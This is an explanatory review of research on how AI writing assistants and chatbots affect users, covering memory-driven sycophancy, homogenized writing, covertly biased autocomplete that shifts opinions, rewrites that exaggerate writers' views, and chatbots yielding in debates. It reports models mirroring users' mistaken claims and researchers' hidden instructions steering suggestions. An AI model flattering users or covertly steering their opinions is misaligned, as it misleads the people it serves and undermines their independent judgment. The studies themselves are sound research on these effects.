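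If Ruth pastes a long report by opponents of the charge into the chat, the assistant may move toward the report's position whatever she thinks of it. If she agrees with the report, the assistant will look like it is adapting to her, although both have moved toward the report. The shift ends with the conversation unless a note carries some of it into later conversations.

### When adapting is a service

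Ruth would reasonably be annoyed by an assistant that ignored everything it knew about her. If she asks for a speech against the charge, it should write one, and if she asks which effects matter most for her night-shift workers, it should put their lack of a bus first. But if she asks whether the charge would reduce traffic, she should get the same answer as Omar, who supports it, because the answer depends on how drivers behave, not on her opinion.

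Jain and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think some mirroring of a user's perspective may help in personal advice but is inappropriate in political discussion, where a model should recognize the user's views and still introduce others. Answers to factual questions shouldn't differ noticeably in meaning depending on who asks.

Many requests fall in between. If Ruth asks for the arguments on both sides, the assistant can reasonably start with the night-shift workers. But if it leaves out air quality because she never mentions it, she gets a worse picture of the debate, even if every sentence is true.

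It also matters whether the user chose the slant. According to Columbia Journalism Review, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT should take a middle position by default but that users should be able to push it a long way, to "super woke" or to conservative. Someone who asks for a conservative assistant knows what they are getting, but if the assistant has inferred a user's politics from old chats, the user may mistake a slanted answer for a neutral one.

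An assistant that disregarded users' views would also lose useful corrections. Bensal and colleagues ran conversations in which the user was right, and looked at questions the model had at first answered wrongly. With notes from the conversation, models switched to the correct answer on 38 to 43% of these questions in science and medicine, and on most of the moral ones. Since the notes moved models toward the user whether the user was right or wrong, a good fix has to preserve useful information while making mistakes less persuasive.

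### What fixes have researchers tested?

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. They also measured how well models could answer questions about long past conversations, to check that the notes were still useful.

| Change to Mem0 | Switched to the user's wrong answer (moral questions) | Correct answers about past conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
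| Take notes from the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Replace the notes with a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as short as the notes, which suggests that the problem is more which parts the software leaves out than how much. But neither of the two most effective changes is ready for a product. The researchers included the assistant's messages by labelling them as the user's, so the notes often recorded the misconception and its correction as one contradictory opinion held by the user. The summaries had no way to handle new information that conflicted with old, which would become a problem over months.

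Mao and colleagues tested four remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate on questions in the same subject area as the claim was 36.3%. It fell to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation, and to 30.3% when the user asked the assistant to correct or delete the note. Telling the assistant to treat every note as unverified worked best, lowering the rate to 27.8%, though it could also make the assistant neglect correct notes. Strongly instructing the assistant beforehand not to save the claim lowered the failure rate across all tasks from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the same as in runs where the assistant had saved nothing.

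Taking a claim back did little in this experiment but nearly eliminated the problem in Bensal and colleagues' study, probably because their simulated users changed their minds during the conversation, before the software took notes on it. The users in this experiment did so after the note existed. If Ruth changes her mind about the charge months later, mentioning it in a chat may not be enough, and it would be safer to correct the note itself. In ChatGPT, she may also have to delete the original chat, because OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chat history and either can supply the old opinion again.

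## How writing with an assistant makes texts more alike

People who write with the same assistant tend to produce texts that are more alike than the texts they write alone. Most of the added similarity seems to come from words and ideas the assistant supplied. Asking the assistant to keep a writer's voice has so far preserved only part of what makes that writer recognizable.

### Likely words for many writers

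Suppose Ruth and Omar both start a sentence with "The charge will". A language model usually picks one of the more likely next words, so their assistants may offer them both "reduce congestion and improve air quality". Without her assistant, Ruth might have written "cost a night cleaner an hour's pay every shift", which a model would rarely suggest.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review research on how language models make texts more alike. They attribute the effect to models' tendency to produce likely continuations and to the number of people who rely on the same few models. Training on human feedback tends to reduce variety further. The result is also skewed toward English-speaking and wealthier populations, who are overrepresented in the training data.

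Accepting a suggestion also takes less effort than composing a sentence. Ruth may like her own sentence better, but the suggested one is good enough and takes one keystroke to accept.

How much this affects two writers depends on how often they accept suggestions and how similar their suggestions are. Suppose that each accepts with probability $a$, independently of the other, and that both receive the same suggestion with probability $s$. The chance that both adopt the same words at a given point is

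$$a^2 s$$

If two writers always receive the same suggestion and each accepts it 70% of the time, the chance that both use it is 49%. If their suggestions match only half the time, the chance that both use the same one falls to about 25%. Real writers don't start the same sentences at the same moment, but the formula shows how two assistants whose suggestions are accepted equally often can differ in how alike they make people's texts.

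### Variety within a text and between texts

An assistant can make each text more varied while making different people's texts more alike. If it replaces Ruth's third "fair" with "equitable", her memo uses a wider variety of words. If it does the same for Omar, their memos share a word that neither would have used without it.

Likeness in wording also differs from likeness in content. Two memos can make the same argument in different words, or use the same stock phrases for opposite arguments. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that essays can come to share claims, themes, examples and narrative elements as well as phrasing. Greater likeness doesn't mean that the individual texts get worse, since an assistant may improve every memo in Ruth's office and still leave the office with fewer ideas.

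### Experiments with essays, stories and short personal texts

For an early experiment in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to write 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When using a model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations. They found the two models about equally useful. With either one, they asked for suggestions about nine times per essay and accepted around 70%, and the model contributed about a third of the final text.

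Padmakumar and He had another model summarize each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much these overlapped with the key points of other essays on the same topic.

| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap with other essays' key points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

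(The share of distinct key points depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but InstructGPT had the lowest share at every threshold tested.)

The increase in overlap was small and statistically significant only for InstructGPT. Writers accepted suggestions from both models equally often (the same $a$ in the formula), so the difference probably arose because InstructGPT's suggestions were more alike (a higher $s$). The five continuations it offered at a time overlapped by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3.

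An assistant can also make texts more alike by suggesting ideas, even when people do the writing themselves. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which 293 people wrote an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five such ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had received help.

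Stories by writers with access to five ideas from GPT-4 scored 8.1% higher for novelty than unassisted stories and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed. The writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test gained the most. But stories by writers with access to ideas were also more similar to one another. The increase was about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among unassisted stories, and it was barely smaller when writers had five ideas to choose from instead of one. Writers seem to have stayed close to GPT-4's ideas, since their stories were about 5% more similar to those ideas than unassisted stories were.

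*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) examined whose writing changes when people use an assistant. The study asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. About half received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o whenever they paused. These suggestions supplied about 53% of the text for Indian writers and 42% for Americans. Indians finished a task 35% faster with them, and Americans 30% faster.

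The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To see which group's writing shifted more, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other. Suggestions moved Indians' writing toward Americans' unassisted writing more than they moved Americans' writing toward Indians', although both effects were small (0.22 and 0.12 standard deviations). The reported significance is probably overstated, because the tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent even though each text appears in many pairs.

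Some of the convergence was in content. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. No Indian writer chose sushi without suggestions, but three of the 36 who had suggestions did. Descriptions of Diwali lost details of worship and gained phrases about warmth and family gatherings. Style seems to have changed as well. A program could tell Indian from American leave requests 82.9% of the time without suggestions and 60% of the time with them, and these emails contain few foods or festivals that would reveal the writer's country. Indian writers also used more varied words with suggestions, which brought them level with the Americans.

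### Light and heavy use

People can avoid much of this by writing most of the text themselves. In the experiment on money and happiness, Abdulhai and colleagues classified 28 of the 55 people with access to GPT-4o mini as light users, who generated less than 40% of their text with it. Some of them only asked it for information or advice. The light users' essays were about as varied as those of the 45 people without access, and the two groups rated their own essays similarly.

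The heavy users' essays contained about half as many pronouns as those written without access to the model, and a third more adjectives. On a map that places essays with similar meanings close together, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster in an area with no unassisted essays. Such maps can exaggerate clusters, and the heavy users were self-selected, but they probably wouldn't all have written so similarly without the model.

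Heavy users felt their essays lacked their own voice and rated them as less creative than people without access rated theirs. Yet they were about as satisfied with their essays, so dissatisfaction may not lead them to use the assistant less. They also didn't report struggling less with the writing, which is surprising if people use the assistant mainly to save effort. The question was about effort in general, so it may have missed the time they saved, which the experiment with Indian and American writers measured directly.

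### When the model edits a finished draft

Writing the first draft without an assistant does less to keep texts distinct than one might expect. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays from 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's.

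Students made small changes that took their essays in different directions. All three models made larger changes that moved the essays in roughly the same direction. On a measure of vocabulary change where 0 means the same mix of words, students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's averaged 0.48 when it was asked for a general revision, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7.

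The models also changed the essays a lot when told to make only minimal edits. They reduced pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%, while students rarely changed the share of any word class by more than 5%. The expert's comments can't be the main cause, since the models changed the essays' emotional language even more without them. The comments could explain part of the change, though, because a model can't act on a comment about weak evidence with only minimal edits.

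If Ruth asks the assistant to tidy up a finished memo, the version she gets back might therefore have more adjectives and fewer sentences that begin with "I". Omar's memo would probably change in the same way.

### Fewer arguments

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared the range of arguments in essays written by people and by models. They collected 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates, and had five models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax) answer the same questions. An argument counted as unique if no other essay in the comparison made substantially the same one. Of the people's main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with only 3.4% of the models' arguments when the researchers took one representative argument from each model.

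One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models wrote in favor of keeping essential hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Other writers argued that ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

The human figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary people, because editors had invited these writers, presumably in part to say different things. Nine of Ruth's colleagues might repeat each other more. But the choice of writers doesn't explain why models from five companies agreed so often.

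Asking a model for a set of essays that differ as much as possible helped only partly. The share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, but each model typically produced only about half of the arguments that people had made. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. Ruth's point about night-shift workers without a bus could easily be among those the models missed, because it depends on knowing the town's timetable.

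Essays that defended the same main argument also differed less when models wrote them. In debates where this comparison was possible, 41.0% of people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often named a specific case or remedy, while the models more often gave general principles and hedged recommendations. The models' essays were also more alike in structure, going straight from a supporting paragraph to a proposal more than twice as often as people's essays did.

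The way companies train models may reinforce this. Kim and colleagues gave pairs of essays to six automatic evaluators, some trained on human preferences, and all six tended to favour essays with common arguments over those with unique ones. A model trained with such an evaluator learns to favour common arguments too.

These models wrote their essays without a human co-writer. Ruth would bring her own argument, so a memo she writes with the assistant should lose less variety than these figures suggest. The loss is more likely in the supporting arguments she lets the assistant fill in.

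### How reliance grows during a session

In the experiment with Indian and American writers, the share of suggestions they accepted, out of those they saw, rose from 9.2% in the first third of a task to 12.1% in the second and 15.9% in the last. Agarwal and colleagues point out that suggestions may improve as the model gets more text to work from, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that writers became less careful.

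In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) gave 302 people up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1. Before each new request, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could complete the task alone and how much they trusted the model to help. On average, confidence fell by about 0.12 points per request and trust rose by about 0.11.

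Participants varied widely around these averages. Confidence stayed stable for 57% of them, fell by at least two points for 27%, and fell and then recovered for 11%. Those whose confidence fell asked the model to edit their text more often than those who stayed confident, and often followed one editing request with another. Their final essays also shared more wording and ideas with the model's answers, and these participants felt less like the essays' authors. People who recovered their confidence asked for feedback more often than those who didn't.

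Ruth may be better off asking for comments instead of edits, but the study can't establish this because it didn't assign people to either approach. Losing confidence may lead people to ask for edits, or seeing the model's polished edits may lower their confidence. The study also covered only a single session, so it's unknown whether people's confidence recovers by the next one.

### Can an assistant preserve a writer's style?

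According to the equations of Thejaswi and colleagues, writers keep all their differences if each uses a model that learns only from that writer. In practice, this depends on how well the model can reproduce the writer's style. The email assistant in *PersonaMail* (2026) learns a writer's preferences because a polite, generic email can lose the writer's humour, casual tone and cultural references.

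In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) tested whether a writer remains recognizable after a model rewrites their text. They used a program that learns authors' habits from their earlier writing and guesses who wrote a new text. All the texts predate generative AI. The table shows how often the program was right before and after a model rewrote the texts to sound clearer and more professional.

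| Texts | Authors | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% |
| Work emails | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% |

The news articles are the exception because each journalist covered a fixed subject, which the rewriting didn't change. For the blogs and emails, most of the loss remained even when the model was told to preserve the author's voice. The main model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, was very small, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash caused nearly as large a drop when they rewrote the blogs for clarity and professionalism.

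The rewritten messages kept some of each writer's individual style. When the program combined eight rewritten messages by the same person, it identified about half of 20 bloggers, compared with one in 20 by guessing. With eight original messages, it identified all of them. Malik and Awan tested only software, so human readers who know the writer might do better or worse.

Correcting only grammar and spelling reduced accuracy far less. With a simpler program that uses words and letter sequences, accuracy on the blogs fell by 5 percentage points. This is compatible with the changes of meaning in the student essays, since deleting a "perhaps" strengthens a claim but hardly alters the style.

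A model can also imitate samples of someone's writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models a few texts by an everyday author and a summary of what a new text should say, and concluded that they still struggled to reproduce the author's style. Other results conflict, according to *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026). Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's imitations failed to fool established programs for verifying authorship, whereas another team designed imitations to fool newer programs and succeeded in up to 78% of cases. An assistant helping with a memo doesn't need to fool such a program, so the results for ordinary imitations are probably the better guide. But after months of use, it could have far more of Ruth's writing to learn from than a few samples, and newer models may be better at imitation.

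Matching a writer's style wouldn't necessarily restore their arguments. Kim and colleagues also gave each model a human writer's short biography, tone and main argument, then asked for an essay from that person's perspective. An assistant might remember similar details about Ruth. Even when one model wrote as several different people who shared a main argument, on average only 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique, compared with 41.0% for the people themselves. An assistant could therefore write in Ruth's blunt sentences, oppose the charge as she does, and still give the same reasons it would give for anyone else who opposes it.

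Writers can also restore their style by hand. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people edit drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows or an apology, until the drafts sounded like them. A model (o4-mini) had written the drafts from details the participants supplied. Editing moved the drafts toward each participant's own style more than toward other people's, so participants weren't just making the text sound generally human.

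The edited texts were still closer in style to the model's writing, and to other participants' edited texts, than to what the same people wrote unaided. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, because people wrote their unassisted texts for different occasions, and a person's vows and apology would differ somewhat in style anyway. But participants felt that the edited texts represented their style as well as the ones they had written alone, perhaps because working on a draft makes it feel like one's own before it sounds that way. Heavy users in the experiment on money and happiness, however, did notice that their voice was missing.

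Personalization also has drawbacks. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) points out that an assistant needs samples of a person's writing, which raises privacy concerns, and that its model of their style may be wrong or too restrictive. If Ruth's assistant learns from the blunt messages she types to it, it may make her condolence letters blunt too.

### Whether the writer changes too

Texts written with an assistant can become more alike even if their writers do not change. Padmakumar and He could check this because their software recorded whether the person or the model wrote each character. In the parts that people typed themselves, they repeated common phrases no more often with a model than without one. The key points they wrote themselves were about as similar across essays with InstructGPT as with GPT-3. Almost all of the increase in similarity came from text that InstructGPT added.

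That is fairly good evidence against an immediate effect on wording, since people typed these parts with the model's suggestions in front of them. It is weak evidence about habits that take months to form, because each essay took only about 15 minutes. The same data might show whether any influence lasts beyond an essay. Each person wrote without a model, with GPT-3, and with InstructGPT, in random order, so one could compare the solo essays of people who had just used a model with those of people who hadn't used one yet.

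The stories are harder to classify. Writers who got an idea from GPT-4 wrote their own sentences, so the idea influenced what they wrote and not just what they accepted. But using an idea once doesn't mean that someone will think of similar ones later. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same people to write another story without help. Writing with a model can also change people's opinions, and researchers would miss that change if they compared only wording.

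## How suggested text changes writers' opinions

People who write with an assistant that favours one side of an issue tend to move toward that side, in both their text and the opinions they report afterwards. In the main experiments, researchers fixed the assistant's position in advance, so any convergence had to come from the writer. But they deliberately made the assistants biased and measured opinions soon after a single session.

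### The social media experiment

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. About half of these people got suggestions arguing that social media is good for society, and the others got suggestions arguing that it is bad.

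The researchers biased GPT-3's suggestions with an instruction that participants couldn't see. They gave the instruction at the start and repeated it just before the participant's latest sentence, because without the repetition the suggestions switched sides when a participant argued strongly for the opposite view. With this setup, 86% of the complete sentences GPT-3 suggested took the intended side.

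Independent judges then labelled the participants' sentences. Compared with people writing alone, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Haste explains only part of this. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the assistants shifted the opinions in the texts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

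Participants then answered a survey about social media. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction. Each shift in opinion was about 0.2 standard deviations, while the texts had shifted by about 0.5. So a text written with a biased assistant can exaggerate the change in its writer's opinion.

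Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. This split is approximate because the researchers asked participants about their earlier opinions only at the end. Participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but only about 14% guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

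### Other issues, and whether warnings help

Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers tested other issues in two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, those who received suggestions in favour of it from GPT-3.5 ended up nearly half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. That is about a quarter of the distance from the middle of the scale to the end.

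The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote, so it could show how much each person's opinion changed. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received biased suggestions from GPT-4 moved toward the assistant's side, and those who wrote alone did not. The gap of several weeks came before the writing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted.

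The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in opinion, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. About three quarters of the people who received suggestions found them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The team wonders whether a warning would work better next to the suggestions, though even then it wouldn't supply the arguments that the assistant left out.

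### Starting from a suggestion instead of an idea

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while people write. They had 19 people write about social media with a similarly biased assistant, then replayed each session right afterwards and asked the participants what they had been thinking.

Participants often paused to plan a sentence, and a suggestion appeared before they had finished thinking. They read it and considered whether they agreed. If they did, or if it at least didn't contradict their views, they often kept it, then adjusted the wording or added an example from their own life. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing because people respond to proposed ideas instead of starting from their own.

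One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another already thought social media was harmful but would probably have given a different reason without the assistant's suggestions. The assistant also influenced some participants who disagreed with it, because they wrote counterarguments and so stayed on the topic it had raised.

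Participants still felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered. Suppose Ruth agrees with ten statements about the car charge, six against it and four in its favour. If the assistant suggests only those four, she can honestly accept them all. Her memo may then be mostly about air quality and traffic flow, with one line on night-shift workers.

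Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, sorting the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics. The assistants were assigned at random, so differences between the groups are good evidence of the assistants' influence. Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, friends and family. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

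This is the clearest evidence that writers converge with an assistant in framing, though an assistant that presented both sides would presumably narrow the range less.

The influence seems to extend to sentences that people write themselves. When participants had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that they wrote about it were about four times as high. The odds that they mentioned it in words they had typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because its suggestions continued what people had already written, so someone who brought up addiction would get more suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues accept that their analysis is not strictly causal.

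Reading suggestions also takes time that writers could spend on their own ideas. On average, participants took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were visible for around 110 seconds. Based on how long people paused when writing alone, the researchers estimate that suggestions would have been visible to them for only 72 seconds, so participants with the assistant probably spent at least 37 seconds evaluating suggestions.

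Models can also change which considerations a text contains when nobody has told them to take a side. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference. Each paper had one review that detection software classified as human-written and one it classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews focused less on a paper's clarity and significance and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it at a larger scale. Their scores were also one point higher on average. Both reviews covered the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain these results. However, reviewers who let a model write for them may differ from those who don't, and the reviews don't show what either group privately thought.

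### Why might writing change an opinion?

One explanation is that the suggestions give writers new information. The assistant may mention something Ruth hadn't considered, such as that buses run faster when there are fewer cars. To test this, the experiment on standardized testing included a third group, who read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. According to Dolan, the list had a weaker effect than the autocomplete, so reading the arguments doesn't seem to explain the whole shift. But this group saw the list only before they began, while the autocomplete group saw suggestions as they wrote and may have paid more attention to them.

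Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the assistant gradually convinced people. Persuasion by argument should build up over time, but the texts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. I find this reason less convincing because the texts include words that people accepted from the assistant, and nobody measured the writers' opinions as they wrote.

A second explanation is that people feel committed to what they have written. They may change their opinion to avoid cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a view that contradicts their own text. Or they may infer their opinion from the text, especially if they had no firm view before. If Ruth has just written three paragraphs in favour of the charge, she may conclude that she is fairly sympathetic to it.

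Producing an argument may affect people differently from reading one. In a field experiment reported in *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing*, Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues (2020) gave some people arguments for a rule and asked others to think of their own. Both groups followed the rule more than a control group did, but only those who came up with their own arguments rated it as more important.

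Feeling in control may strengthen this effect. *Re-Examining the Agentic Shift* reports that people persuaded themselves more effectively after experiencing high agency, while an authority persuaded them more effectively after they experienced low agency. If this applies to co-writing, the sense of control that participants described could make them more open to influence. This is uncertain because, although writing against one's own view tends to shift attitudes, it is doubtful whether the shift depends on having freely chosen to write.

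The third explanation is ease of recall. When writers take the survey, the assistant's arguments are fresh in their minds, and other arguments take more effort to remember. This could explain why the shift reportedly also occurred among the roughly 30% of participants in the testing experiment who accepted no suggested words, so accepting the assistant's text doesn't seem necessary for the shift. But these participants also wrote essays, and if the suggestions influenced what they chose to write about, they may have become committed to what they wrote.

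The experiments can therefore separate the effect of reading arguments from that of writing with suggestions, but they can't separate commitment from ease of recall. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team hadn't designed them to identify a specific mechanism. Asking the same people again some weeks later would help separate the two. If the assistant's arguments were only easier to remember, the shift should largely disappear as they fade from memory. A shift that came from commitment or a convincing argument could last longer.

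### When a text misstates its writer's opinion

An assistant can also change the opinion a text expresses without changing the writer's mind. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the United Kingdom to rate their agreement with political proposals, and to list their reasons and write a paragraph for each one. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph.

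The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion. Participants made changes in only 23% of cases, mostly minor ones, and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63%. A separate group of 10,017 people rated the paragraphs on scales from 0 to 100 without knowing who had written them. The table compares the changes in these ratings with the writers' ratings of how acceptable they would find such changes, also from 0 to 100.

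| How the writer or text seemed | Change with AI | How acceptable to writers |
|---|---|---|
| Politically extreme | +4.5 | 35 |
| Clear | +9.5 | 81 |
| Relevant | +8.7 | 72 |
| Informative | +23.4 | 73 |

The AI also made writers seem 7.8 points more confident. All three models distorted readers' impressions by similar amounts. The distortion was largest when a model had only the writer's rating to work from and smallest when it rewrote a full paragraph. If Ruth asks for a paragraph against the charge and gives no reasons, readers may think she opposes it more firmly than she does.

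When AI had helped with the text, readers' impressions were also further from what the writers had said about themselves. This is good evidence that a text can misstate its writer's opinion. The study doesn't report asking writers for their opinions again afterwards, so those may have changed too. In about half the cases where writers preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than the one they had written. They may have found the words they had been looking for, or the paragraph may have slightly changed their minds.

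Röttger and colleagues found that AI made people seem more extreme, which appears to conflict with the experiment on money and happiness, in which heavy users wrote more neutral essays. The results may differ because Röttger and colleagues always gave the models the writer's position, which the models could then state more forcefully. People writing about money could ask for an essay without specifying a side, and a model may then default to a balanced answer. The studies also measured stance differently, so this explanation needs testing.

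Warnings didn't help here either. In a follow-up with 669 writers, those told that AI might make them seem more extreme didn't edit its text more or reject it more often. Asking the model to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect.

The successful approach was to have the model write several versions and use software to pick the one that readers would probably judge closest to the writer's own position. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 to 3.4 points. But it also made writers seem less confident and their text less clear, and the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%. A company that trains its assistant to please users may therefore have little reason to make this change.

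The exaggeration can influence other people too. In another experiment, readers moved 1.4 points more toward the position in a paragraph when AI had helped write it. AI-assisted paragraphs that only slightly distorted the writer's view were not significantly more persuasive than unassisted ones. If Ruth's memo overstates her opposition, it may move colleagues toward a stronger position than she holds.

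### An assistant that already agrees with the writer

Ruth's own assistant is unlikely to have a hidden instruction to support the car charge. It is more likely to lean toward her views, because it uses her text and perhaps notes from earlier chats to generate suggestions. Even GPT-3 tended to follow a writer's opinion unless the researchers kept steering it back. An assistant like that wouldn't persuade Ruth to support the charge, but it could suggest another argument against it each time she pauses.

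A user whose assistant shares her view might also be less likely to notice its slant. In the social media experiment, people accepted more suggestions from an assistant that shared their view and were less likely to find it unbalanced. Repeatedly writing in favor of the same view could make her more certain of it, but none of these experiments tested that, since they gave everyone a fixed assistant for one session.

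Ruth could protect some of her own ideas by writing them down first, as Naaman does before turning to AI. Bhat and colleagues suggest that designers could also help by having the assistant complete a sentence only once the writer's direction is clear, and show new ideas to the side, with several alternatives. Ruth could then finish her point about the night-shift workers before the assistant offers another.

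## Opinion change when user and assistant discuss an issue

When a person and a chatbot argue about a controversial issue, both tend to move toward the other's position, and the chatbot moves more. This evidence comes mainly from one experiment with an unusual setup, and its analysis probably understates how far the people moved. Much larger experiments have found that chatbots instructed to persuade can shift people's opinions by about a tenth of the scale in around ten minutes. Giving the chatbot facts about the user adds little to this effect on political issues, though it may matter more for personal decisions.

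### A debate in which both sides could move

Suppose Ruth argues with an assistant that supports the car charge. Most persuasion experiments would record only whether she changed her mind. In the debates described earlier, Jiang and colleagues also tracked the chatbot's position.

They recruited 266 adults in the United States and prepared 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. Participants rated their agreement with one statement and explained their view. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

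- The control group read a single statement from GPT-4o that opposed their view. They could also search the web, and they had to reflect for at least ten minutes.
- The standard group debated with GPT-4o, which argued the opposite side, for at least ten minutes.
- The personalized group had the same kind of debate, but the model also received the opinion they had just given and a short portrait of them, based on their background, personality and views on related issues.

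Afterwards, participants rated the statement again, and the model rated it too. The researchers collected ratings on a nine-point scale and converted them to a five-point scale for the analysis.

| | Control | Standard chatbot | Personalized chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in the person's rating, in either direction | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Average change in the model's rating | 0 | 1.19 | 1.48 |
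| Average gap before | 3.42 | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| Average gap after | 3.44 | 1.71 | 1.65 |

The gap is the distance between the two ratings, from 0 to 4 points. It closed mainly because the chatbot changed its rating in just over half of the debates. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted, while the chatbot's answers changed substantially.

### How far did the people move?

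The conclusion about people rests on comparing the control group's average change of 0.75 with 0.87 and 0.93 in the debates. Neither difference is statistically significant. But these averages don't account for direction, so someone who moves from 2 to 1, away from the chatbot, counts the same as someone who moves from 2 to 3. An average of 0.75 could mean that people moved toward the opposing view, or that they moved in both directions, with no net change on average.

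The gaps help to settle this. In the control group only the person could move, and the gap hardly changed, so people's movements must have cancelled out. In the standard group the gap shrank by 1.75 points. The model had started at the very end of the scale and could move only toward the person, so its whole average change of 1.19 went toward closing the gap. The rest must have come from the people:

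$$1.75 - 1.19 = 0.56$$

The same calculation gives about 0.4 for the personalized group. Both figures are minimums, because in the few pairs where the user and assistant swapped positions, some of the movement widened the gap again after they had passed each other.

People who debated with the chatbot moved toward it by about half a point, while people who read a statement did not move toward it. Jiang and colleagues did not report a test of this difference, but judging by the spread of the ratings, it is unlikely to be due to chance in the standard group. The chatbot moved further than the people did, accounting for about two thirds of the narrowing of the gap between them in the standard group and about three quarters in the personalized group.

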